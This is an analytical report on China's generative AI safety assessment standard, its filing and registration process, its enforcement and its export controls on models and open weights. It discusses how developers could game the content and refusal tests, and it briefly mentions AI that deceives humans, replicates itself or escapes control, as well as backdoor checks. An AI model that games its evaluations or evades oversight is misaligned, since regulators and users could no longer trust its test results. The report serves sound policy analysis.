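TC260-003 also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, but the national standard has no such ban. Government policy on foreign data may explain the change. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the government wants Chinese models to benefit from websites that people in China can't visit. The government leaves AI companies to censor what their models tell users.

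### Building the test material

The developer prepares a keyword list and three banks of questions. The list needs at least 10,000 keywords and weekly updates. It should include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the core-values group and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so the developer chooses the other 7,500.

The main question bank tests the content of the model's answers. It needs at least 2,000 questions, with monthly updates, and must cover every language and type of output that the service offers. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions for each core-values and discrimination risk, and 20 for each of the others:

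(8 + 9) × 50 + (5 + 7 + 2) × 20 = 850 + 280 = 1,130 questions

The developer therefore decides what the remaining 870 questions, over 40% of the bank, are about. A conscientious developer would use them to probe the model's weak points, but another could write 870 questions that the model always handles well. The model could then give bad answers to 200 of the other 1,130, nearly 18%, and still score 90% over the whole bank. The standard also sets no difficulty level for the 1,130. The main restraint on developers is that officials will see the questions.

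The two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test which questions the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, with at least 20 for each core-values risk and each discrimination risk. The other contains questions it should answer, with at least 20 on each listed topic.

Regulators may expect much more than these minimums. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article saying that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. TC260-003 already suggested the 2,000 minimum at that time. According to 9to5Mac, the newspaper's 2025 report gives 2,000 and mentions specialised agencies that coach companies to pass. It is unclear whether the regulator still asks for the larger numbers.

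### Testing the answers

The tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank, puts them to the model, and has people mark the answers. In a second round, software uses keywords and classifiers to mark the answers to another draw of at least 1,000 questions. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of answers must pass in each round. TC260-003 had separate rounds for human markers, keywords and classifiers, so the newer method requires slightly less testing.

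The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so the 90% mark applies to the model without the service's filters. The mark allows a failure rate of up to 10% on deliberately provocative questions, which is less alarming because users see the output after filtering. It also means that China tests the underlying model, although its law regulates services. The Guangzhou government asks companies for test accounts with and without the extra filtering so that officials can compare the two.

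The refusal test uses at least 300 questions from each of the smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. Press reports sometimes confuse this test with the main one. A model can pass the 2,000 questions in the main bank by giving acceptable answers, but 9to5Mac states that Apple's Chinese AI service must refuse 95% of them.

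Testers also inspect the service around the model. The company must screen what users type, publish a rule for suspending people who repeatedly enter illegal content, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Users must be able to stop the company from training on their conversations, for example through a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. A model that runs on a phone needs an on-device module that reviews the model's output and keeps logs.

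Each part of the assessment counts as compliant only if every required result in it is satisfactory. A model that scored 97% on content but refused 6% of the questions it should answer would fail the part on output. The developer must reassess the model after any important update.

### What the samples can and cannot detect

Suppose that 88% of Model A's answers are acceptable, two points short of the pass mark. If the tester draws 1,000 questions independently, Model A will give 880 acceptable answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10. It needs 900, which is nearly two standard deviations above its average. The chance of that is about 3%. The same calculation for other models gives:

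| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one round of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The test is therefore good at separating models clearly below the mark from those clearly above it. Passing both rounds by luck is even less likely than passing one. If the two rounds were independent and the marking was accurate, a model with a true rate of 88% would pass both less than once in 1,000 attempts. A bank of only 2,000 questions also makes a lucky pass less likely, because each round covers half of it. If that model always answered a given question the same way, its chance of passing one round would fall to about 0.4%.

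These figures assume that the developer tests honestly. The standard does not limit how many times a developer may repeat a round with a new sample. With ten tries at the human-marked round, Model A's chance of passing at least once rises from 3% to about 24%.

The developer also writes the questions, and the standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. It doesn't require the developer to keep those questions out of the final test. A model trained on the test questions could score far above 90% and do much worse on unfamiliar ones. Tests run by officials guard against this, as long as they use questions the developer has not seen.

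The score also depends on how accurately answers are marked, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy for classifiers. If a classifier missed half of all bad answers, a model with a true pass rate of 82% would score 91%. The human-marked round should reveal a gap that large.

#### Rare failures

Now suppose that Model A gives a truly dangerous answer once in every 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in a round of 1,000 is:

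1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

Over both rounds, testers would have about an 18% chance of seeing the failure. They would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance. The banks of 20,000 to 70,000 questions that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2024 would be about the right size if testers used every question.

Finding the failure wouldn't change the result, however, because one bad answer in 1,000 still leaves a score of 99.9%, and the standard has no rule that some answers are too dangerous to allow even once. If the same failure rate held in everyday use, a service giving a million answers a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous ones.

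#### Failures concentrated in one area

The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together. If a 2,000-question bank has only 20 questions on privacy, a model can get all of them wrong and lose just one percentage point. A model that failed every question on nine of the 14 risks with a 20-question minimum, but answered the rest correctly, would score about 91% and usually pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this but require more questions, since 20 are too few to measure a failure rate with any precision.

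### The duty to answer

A refusal rarely contains slander or subversion, so a model could do well on content by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. To prevent this, the standard includes a bank of questions that the model should answer, and a chatbot that refused every question mentioning the Communist Party would fail. The questions cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

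This part of the standard is sensible, and other countries could copy it. A safety test that only penalises bad answers encourages developers to build useless products, and a chatbot that won't discuss depression or pregnancy can also do harm.

Under the main text, developers are to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that clearly try to draw out illegal content, and to answer everything else. This duty to answer does not open up political debate. Euronews (2024) reported that the rules had led China's most popular chatbots to decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A model can pass both halves of the refusal test by describing the structure of the National People's Congress and refusing to discuss the protests. The test measures only whether the model answered, so an evasive or one-sided reply to a history question counts as an answer.

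The standard calls for developers to take technical measures that bring answers closer to scientific common sense and "mainstream" understanding, but it sets no pass mark for general accuracy. A tester checks that these measures exist, but doesn't have to determine how often the model is wrong.

Deciding which questions belong in which of the two refusal banks is difficult, and officials don't always help. Euronews reports that an AI company told the *Financial Times* its model had failed the first round of official testing for unclear reasons. It passed later, after some guesswork. The published standard should have reduced this problem, but it doesn't include the regulator's own questions.

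### Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control

The list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, hacking, or an AI system escaping human control. TC260-003 did, in a clause of its general provisions on the long-term risks of generative AI. Service providers were to pay close attention to those risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and focus on the danger that people might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

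The national standard omits the clause, and has no chapter of general provisions or similar wording elsewhere. The loss is limited because the clause never came with a test, a threshold or a list of questions, so a company could have satisfied it by stating that it was paying attention. But it did give officials a reason to ask about these dangers during a filing, and they now need another one. The committee's separate, non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework now covers such risks.

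A developer can still fit some questions about weapons into the existing list. A request for bomb-making instructions could come under terrorism, national security or harm to people's health, and a request for a computer virus could come under the catch-all for illegal content. A good test bank might well include both requests, and the model should refuse them.

Even then, the result would measure refusals rather than capabilities. The standard does require security audits of the code and regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. These protect the model from attackers, but they don't measure what the model could do to other people's computers.

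*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reads the standard more generously, treating its numerical thresholds as further evidence that Chinese regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". The thresholds show that regulators will set numerical safety limits and expect companies to meet them, but the thresholds limit only the share of unacceptable text. A capability-based standard would need tasks for the model to attempt and a level of success that triggers stronger safeguards.

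The standard is also looser than TC260-003 in other ways. TC260-003 required any company building on another developer's foundation model to use one that had already completed a filing. Geopolitechs noticed that the 2024 draft of the national standard left this out, and read the change as permission to build services on foreign open models such as Meta's Llama 3. The final text also omits this requirement. It drops a requirement to assess the supply chain for chips and software, and no longer specifies how many illegal inputs a user can enter before the service must suspend them.

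### Can China enforce it?

CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in Chinese AI. It points to the added detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. A company that releases a new model every few months has a strong incentive to skimp on paperwork that customers never see.

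There is evidence that the authorities enforce the wider system. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the internet regulator may take down public AI services that have not filed, especially if they have many users or generate illegal content. It reports that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic output. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), a law firm's update, describes a marked increase in AI enforcement in November and December 2025, just after the standard took effect. A *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Magzter says authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content during a three-month campaign.

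This resolves only part of CSET's doubt. Officials can find an unfiled chatbot by looking in an app store, and they can rerun the output tests with their own questions. Checking whether millions of people agreed to the use of their personal information is much harder. An inspector can ask for the records behind a sample, but the company holds both the data and the records. Officials may also not want to push companies for proof. According to the same *Wall Street Journal* article, people familiar with the government's thinking said it was wary of holding back innovation by regulating too heavily.

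## Filing with the Chinese regulator and obtaining a decision

Once the safety assessment is finished, Model A's developer can apply to launch the chatbot. It applies to the CAC's office in the province where it registered its Chinese company. Companies have to learn parts of the procedure by asking. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that sells help with filings, warns that no single public checklist covers every province.

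*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes in more detail what officials do with an application. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers contradicted each other on some points, and the procedures they described kept changing, so some details may be out of date.

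### Filing or registration

The developer first has to choose a route. Filing is for services that run their own or an adapted model, while registration is for applications that directly call a model already filed. Sabio's guide sorts common products roughly as follows:

| What the company does | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Runs a model it trained itself | Filing |
| Runs an open-weights model on its own servers | Filing |
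| Changes a model's weights | Filing |
| Calls a filed model through a programming interface | Registration |
| Adds instructions or a searchable set of documents to a filed model | Usually registration |
| Calls a foreign model that nobody has filed in China | Registration generally not available |
| Offers the tool only to its own employees | Generally neither |

It is hard to tell whether a fine-tuned model needs a registration or a filing. Sabio treats any change to the weights as a reason to file, but the lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026) point out in *企业AI备案了吗？* that no public rule sets how much fine-tuning turns a registration into a filing. They would consider whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed materially, who controls the model and who is responsible for its output.

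China therefore has no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule for modified models. This is inconvenient for a small firm that has fine-tuned a filed model on its customer emails, because it has to ask the provincial office whether it must file. But the lack of such a rule also leaves officials free to demand a filing for a modification that removes a model's refusals, even if it took little compute.

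Some companies don't realise that they need to file or register. 朱 and 吕 describe one that added a question-answering feature to its product by calling a model that had already been filed. The company assumed that the model's filing covered the feature, but local officials disagreed during an inspection and told it to file or register.

### The separate algorithm filing

Many generative AI services also need an algorithm filing, which China introduced in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms. Chambers calls the combination a "dual filing" requirement, in which providers submit the algorithm filing to the central CAC and the generative AI filing to the provincial office.

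The algorithm filing is the easier of the two. The Guangzhou government's guide lists four documents: a signed commitment, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the information the company proposes to publish. Under the 2022 rules, a company can file up to ten working days after its service starts. Bit Wise's sources called this procedure largely a formality and said companies usually complete it first.

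One model may need several algorithm filings. Baidu has one for the consumer app and website of its Ernie model and another for the products it sells to businesses.

### From application to filing number

Besides the assessment report, keyword list and test questions, the company submits its user service agreement and its rules for people who label training data, as Bit Wise reports. According to Sabio, the company also describes the model's architecture, version, computing resources and reliance on other suppliers. It should keep evidence of where its data came from, such as licences and contracts, in case officials ask for it.

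Officials then try the model through test accounts, and Sabio advises the developer to have a technical contact ready to answer their questions. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing, but Bit Wise could not find out to whom. Sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents, and practice may differ between provinces. The sources agreed that officials care most about content.

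If the answers are unsatisfactory, the developer adjusts the model and officials test it again, which can take several rounds. Officials can also ask about training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Article 19 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to explain these to inspectors, who must keep trade secrets confidential.

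A filing then goes to the central CAC for a second review, while a registration ends at the local office. It is unclear how much of the provincial work the central office repeats.

A service whose filing succeeds receives a filing number. Provincial offices announce new filings on a rolling basis, and Beijing's total had reached 279 by 19 August 2026, according to CCTV's *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The central CAC collects these into a national list, which it has updated every two months in 2026. The app must then show the model's name and filing number (or, for a registered application, its launch number) in a prominent place or on its product page.

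#### How long it takes

The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. In February 2026, Beijing officials said one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Advisers quote longer periods. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months for a filing, two to three for a registration and two to five or more for an algorithm filing.

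The advisers may be counting preparation time that the Beijing city government leaves out. Both also have a stake in the figures they give, since the city wants to attract AI companies and the advisers want clients. Model A's developer would be sensible to plan for about six months, especially if this is its first filing.

#### How a filing goes wrong

Sabio names a mismatch between the documents and the product as a common cause of delay. Suppose Model A's assessment report describes a filter that blocks requests for other people's home addresses, but an official using a test account asks for an address and gets one, perhaps because the engineers switched the filter off to make the chatbot faster. The developer then has to repair the filter and show that it works, and the official has a reason to doubt the rest of the report.

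Other filings are returned because of poor answers, and poor records can also lead to a return. A developer that bought training data years ago may no longer have the contracts. Foreign companies often struggle to provide detailed enough records of data collected overseas.

The public sees almost none of this process. The CAC publishes successful filings but not failed ones, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail. A company whose model does badly changes the model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. Outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that never applied.

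The tech news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed a filing. That share is not a pass rate, because the total includes 60 models built by universities and research institutes, which may never have intended to offer them to the public.

#### Updates

The Interim Measures require providers to file changes and to cancel filings they no longer need, but don't define how large a change must be before it has to be filed. A developer that trained Model A further would have to repeat the national standard's tests and ask the provincial office whether the filing needed amending.

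Companies return to the regulator when they extend a service. Apple completed the filing for its phone AI service in July 2026 and had done the same for tablets and laptops by 9 November, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Formal changes seem to be rare, however. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that only one filed service changed its details in September and October, although more than 1,100 services were already on the list and Chinese developers release new models every few months. Some developers probably file new versions as new services, while others may consider them too minor to report. Many names on the list, such as "DeepSeek" and "Moonshot", have no version number. A filing number on an app therefore shows that a model of that name once passed, but the app may now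 run a different model.

### The registry in numbers

China added 446 filed services and 330 registered applications in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). That brought the totals since publication began in April 2024 to 748 services and 435 applications. The list grew faster in 2026. The later figures below come from CAC notices, some as reported by 朱 and 吕 and by Sabio.

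| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filed | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–April 2026 | 120 | 95 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings have been fairly steady since May, at about two a day. Registrations more than tripled from May–June to September–October. A national crackdown on unfiled services, which began at the end of April, may explain much of this increase, although the number of apps built on other companies' models was probably growing anyway.

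A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering a lighter process for lower-risk models. The list had 190 entries that August and now has more than six times as many. The regulator may have hired more testers or become more efficient, but it may also be spending less time on each model.

### What happens to services that don't file

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers to the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) puts the fine for operating without a filing at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, plus confiscation. The maximum is under $15,000,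 so a large company has much more to fear from a suspension.

App stores can stop a service before officials get involved. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. According to the law firm Han Kun, the store said the apps lacked permits required under earlier rules on synthetic media.

The filing system now gets similar help from Huawei, which added a check on generative AI filings to its app store during the 2026 crackdown, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). An unfiled app that fails the check loses an important way to reach phone users, and officials don't have to find it themselves.

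The crackdown was to last four months, and MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists failure to file among its first-phase targets. The CAC also opened a channel for the public to report AI services. By early July, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. This total also covers cases of weak content filters, missing labels and poisoned training data, so it doesn't show how many products had skipped a filing.

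Individual cases give a better idea of the penalties. A CAC enforcement notice of 15 September 2026 describes two:

- A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that offered AI chat and image generation. It had not labelled the output as AI-generated or met the security assessment requirements. Officials ordered it offline.
- A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed users' questions to several companies' models. It had not carried out a security assessment. Officials warned it, ordered it to correct the problem and told it to discipline those responsible.

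In both cases the CAC named the missing assessment as the violation, not the missing number. It cited the 2018 rules on services that can sway public opinion, so a company that thinks only about the generative AI filing may overlook an older duty. The notice mentions no fine in either case, although six of the eight other companies and organisations on the list, most of which had mishandled data or neglected security, were fined.

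The Jiangsu case also shows a weakness in the system. A relay site can offer other companies' models to the public under a new name without anyone testing the combination. Officials found these two sites only after they had opened.

### Is it a licence?

Two scholars contrasted in Bit Wise disagree about whether Chinese AI companies need permission to launch their services or only have to register them. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who have observed that many firms merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices, without obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan argues that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety, which makes the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process".

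The law's wording and drafting history both favour Zhang's view. Article 17 refers to filing, while Article 23 deals separately with permits, which providers need only where another law requires them. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the April 2023 draft made providers apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The final Article 17 does not include the words setting that timing, and it refers to the 2022 rules, which allowed companies to file after launch.

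Practice supports Sheehan's view, at least for a company with its own model. Officials get access to the model before launch, send it back for more training and decide when to issue the number. The company must display that number, and a major app store checks for it. Model A's developer would gain nothing by arguing that it had a right to launch on the day it filed.

The two scholars may partly be describing different procedures. An algorithm filing is close to record-keeping, and registration is much lighter than a full filing because officials have already examined the underlying model. For a public chatbot running on a new model, a full filing is effectively a licence. The mild penalty in the Jiangsu case is weak evidence against this, since officials could have suspended the sites if the company had refused to comply.

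Whether the process is legally a filing or a licence still matters to the applicant. A formal licensing law would normally give officials a deadline and require them to explain a refusal. The Interim Measures do neither, and a developer whose model is repeatedly sent back for another round of review never receives a refusal it could challenge. The CAC therefore has most of the power of a licensing authority with fewer of the obligations. The system is also easy to tighten, because officials who wanted to test for dangerous capabilities would already have accounts to test with, the developer's attention and the ability to delay the launch.

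### Foreign models and published weights

A foreign developer can't avoid the procedure by running its service from abroad. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice can mean blocking them. A Chinese app that calls an unfiled foreign model normally can't register.

The foreign developer could file its own model, but it would need a suitable Chinese company to submit the application, servers in China, and detailed records of its training data. Many foreign companies find it more practical to build their Chinese product on a model that a Chinese developer has already filed. A foreign brand can complete the filing process. In July 2026, the CAC announced seven newly filed phone services, including Apple Intelligence.

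Bit Wise suggests that the procedure may also lead some Chinese developers to focus on business customers first, or to launch overseas while they wait for a decision at home. However, industry insiders said that officials sometimes extend the process to products meant only for companies.

If Model A's developer only publishes the weights and a start-up uses them to build a health chatbot for the public, the start-up has to file. It then has to account for training data that it didn't collect and may never have seen, so it depends on the developer's records and willingness to share them.

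It is less clear which filing a company needs if the publisher has already filed the same model for its own chatbot. According to Sabio, anyone who runs an open model independently needs a full filing. 朱 and 吕 apply that requirement specifically to open models that have not already completed one. The company should ask its provincial office before it builds anything.

The regulator may first test an open model months after its release, when another company wants to use it in a public product. If the regulator sent that company's chatbot back for more training, the copies that other people had already downloaded would not change.

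## Severe risks and the release of model weights in China

China has no binding test of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, break into a computer network or escape human control. Several other Chinese measures address these dangers, but most are advice, drafts or company promises. The table shows their status in early December 2026, along with the two binding checks already described.

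| Measure | Status | What it does about severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment and filing | Binding for public services | Tests content, not dangerous capabilities |
| Ethics review | Binding | Committees review AI projects, and experts review certain high-risk ones |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary | Describes risks and recommends safeguards |
| Registration of technology exports | Binding since 16 October 2026 | Tells the commerce ministry about transfers abroad, without a safety test |
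| Revised export catalogue | Draft | Would ban or restrict the export of some AI technologies |
| Companies' own risk policies | Voluntary | Depends on the company |

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the committee that drafted the national standard, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework is a technical document, so developers are not legally required to follow it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" whose main value is in preparing for more detailed rules.

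That first version sorted risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and include biased training data and models whose reasoning nobody can explain. Application risks come from its use and include deepfakes and criminals obtaining knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, which range from job losses and the electricity use of data centres to AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control.

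Version 2.0 of the framework came out on 15 September 2025. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting under the guidance of the CAC. According to Geopolitechs, the new version added more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life. It recommends that companies be able to roll a model back to an earlier version during development if the new one has problems, check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keep logs once the system is running. It also recommends kill switches.

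These precautions are sensible for a service that runs on the developer's own computers, but they are much less effective for a model whose weights are public, because the developer has no control over the copies. Version 2.0 does list open-source security among its governance measures. It also recommends evaluation systems and grading risks by sector, but according to the official announcement, the drafters were still exploring how to grade risk.

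Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. By then, the country's AI regulator had already flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks, according to a 10 September report in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The new version is still a framework, and developers can launch a chatbot or publish weights without showing anyone that they have followed it.

This could change without a new law. The national standard also began as one of TC260's technical documents. The committee could turn parts of the framework into a standard in the same way, and the CAC could then ask for the results during a filing. Geopolitechs describes the CAC as cautious about issuing new binding rules on AI, and satisfied with keeping its influence through the committee's annual updates. If that is right, a new standard is more likely than a new law.

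Courts may also give developers a reason to take the framework seriously. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion on AI liability. For generative AI that exists only as software, a victim must show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe compared with its users.

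A company in such a case would want to show that it had looked for the danger beforehand, and a published framework is an obvious guide to what a careful company looks for. But lawsuits come after the harm. Liability is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company anyway, and it is hard to impose when nobody can trace the model an attacker used.

### Announcement No. 48

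The Chinese measure that comes closest to controlling the release of model weights is a proposed change to export controls. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to the commerce ministry's text (商务部, 2026), 23 of them concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar power.

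The draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26. Reports on the draft name several of the AI entries:

- **AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code.** Export would be prohibited.
- **Core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data.** Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists this as prohibited, along with agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work.
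- **AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.** Export would need a licence.
- **Models with more than 2 trillion parameters.** Export would be restricted, as the business news outlet Caixin reports in 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the controls. In published answers to reporters, a spokesperson warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use malware-writing AI against critical infrastructure, and said that the controls would help keep AI under human control. The proposal also has clear commercial and strategic motives. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as the latest move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. The draft also covers designs for advanced AI chips, which have little to do with the misuse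 of models.

Even if safety were the only motive, an export control would be an incomplete safety measure because it only limits who outside China can get a technology. A criminal inside China with access to the same model can do just as much damage.

#### What a parameter limit measures

Model A has 1 trillion parameters, half the draft's threshold. If a Chinese company had developed it, the company could ignore the entry containing that threshold but would still have to check the other AI entries.

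Some Chinese models already exceed the limit. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the largest open model in the world, according to People's Daily Online (2026). MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has since unveiled M4, which has 2.7 trillion parameters.

A parameter count is easy to check, since anyone with the file can count the numbers in it. It is a worse guide to capability than training compute. Take two models with 2 trillion parameters, both trained on 30 trillion tokens. One uses all its parameters for every token, and the other is a mixture of experts that uses 100 billion:

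6 × (2 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP
6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The first model took 20 times as much compute as the second, yet a size limit treats them alike. Distillation could also bring a capable model under the limit, as it can with the EU's compute threshold. The entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery could cover such models because they describe what a technology does, but it is hard to say when they apply to a general model. Most capable models can write some malware and find some bugs, and a rule that covered all of them would make the size limit pointless.

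#### The registration duty already in force

The list is a draft, but it already has legal effect. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on the commerce ministry's online platform. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that had started but were not complete. Under 商务部's announcement, a company must register when:

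1. it transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
2. it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
3. the technology's owner, or whoever controls it, changes to a foreign party;
4. the ministry specifically tells it to.

In its registration, the company gives details of itself and the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. It doesn't have to supply test results, so officials learn from the registration that a powerful model is about to leave the country, but not whether it is dangerous.

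The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December, so exporters were still working under the temporary registration rule.

### Does publishing weights count as an export?

The ministry treats open-sourcing as a technology export. In the same answers to reporters, its spokesperson listed it among the exports that would qualify for automatic licences once the catalogue is final. The ministry wants these exports to go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them. Technology that is already public, through an open release or an academic paper, would fall outside the controls.

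Other ways of reaching foreign users get different treatment:

| How foreign users get a restricted model | Treatment under the proposed rules |
|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version running on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
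| Installed on other servers abroad | Export, needing a licence |
| Published weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

The temporary rule is less explicit because none of its four triggers mentions open release. The second trigger probably covers it, because a permissive licence, such as the MIT licence DeepSeek uses for most of its weights, gives everyone, including people abroad, permission to use the model.

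Developers seem to have read the rule this way. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, both for releasing models openly and for licensing them overseas. The announcement came six days after the duty began, which suggests that registration was a quick formality rather than a technical review.

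The registration form is poorly suited to open releases. A company that licenses a model to a bank in Malaysia can name the recipient, the country and the price, but one that uploads weights to a public website has no particular recipient and makes them available in every country for free. The ministry can still use the form to learn which models are coming, but not who will use them.

The exemption for public technology also leaves a gap because the announcement doesn't specify how much a model must change before it counts as a different technology. Suppose a company published a model with 2.5 trillion parameters in September 2026 and trained it further in November to make it much better at finding software flaws. The September weights are exempt, but the November weights are new, so the company would be wise to register them.

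The automatic licence presumably covers only restricted technologies, since a company could otherwise get round a ban by publishing the technology. A developer whose model is very good at writing malware therefore faces more legal risk than one whose model is merely large. If officials decided that a model contained prohibited technology, publishing its weights would be illegal, whatever the developer's reasons.

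### Will the controls end open release?

The proposal alarmed many people outside China. On the day of the announcement, Saillofest (2026) asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* whether the proposal meant the end of large Chinese open models.

The case that it does rests mostly on the power the government would gain. Until now, a Chinese developer could upload weights without asking anybody. Under the proposed catalogue, it would need a licence for a restricted model, and the government could later stop issuing that licence automatically. The ministry says it will adjust the catalogue as technology changes, and it can already demand registration in new situations by issuing a notice. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't stopping open releases now but is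 making clear that it can. Start-ups and research institutes around the world that depend on these models would suffer most if it did.

More of the evidence suggests that open-weight releases will continue, at least for the next year or so. Old releases are exempt from the controls, and new ones qualify for automatic licences. Two leading developers completed registration within a week. The weights of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Concordia AI also concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

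China also has strong reasons to keep releasing open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, published in August, lists several. Open models win goodwill abroad, bring customers to Chinese cloud companies and help start-ups attract money and staff. They also undercut expensive American models. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they benefit when users run the models on their own hardware. The government's diplomatic plans also depend on sharing. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the commerce ministry promises extra help with technology exports between member countries.

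The current controls are therefore unlikely to end open release, but they give the government a new point at which it could stop a particular model. It may eventually treat models differently according to their risk. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the benefits of open weights against their dangers. One way to do this would be to license most models automatically and require a substantive review for a few. The ministry would need capability tests to decide which tier each model belonged in.

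### What developers do on their own

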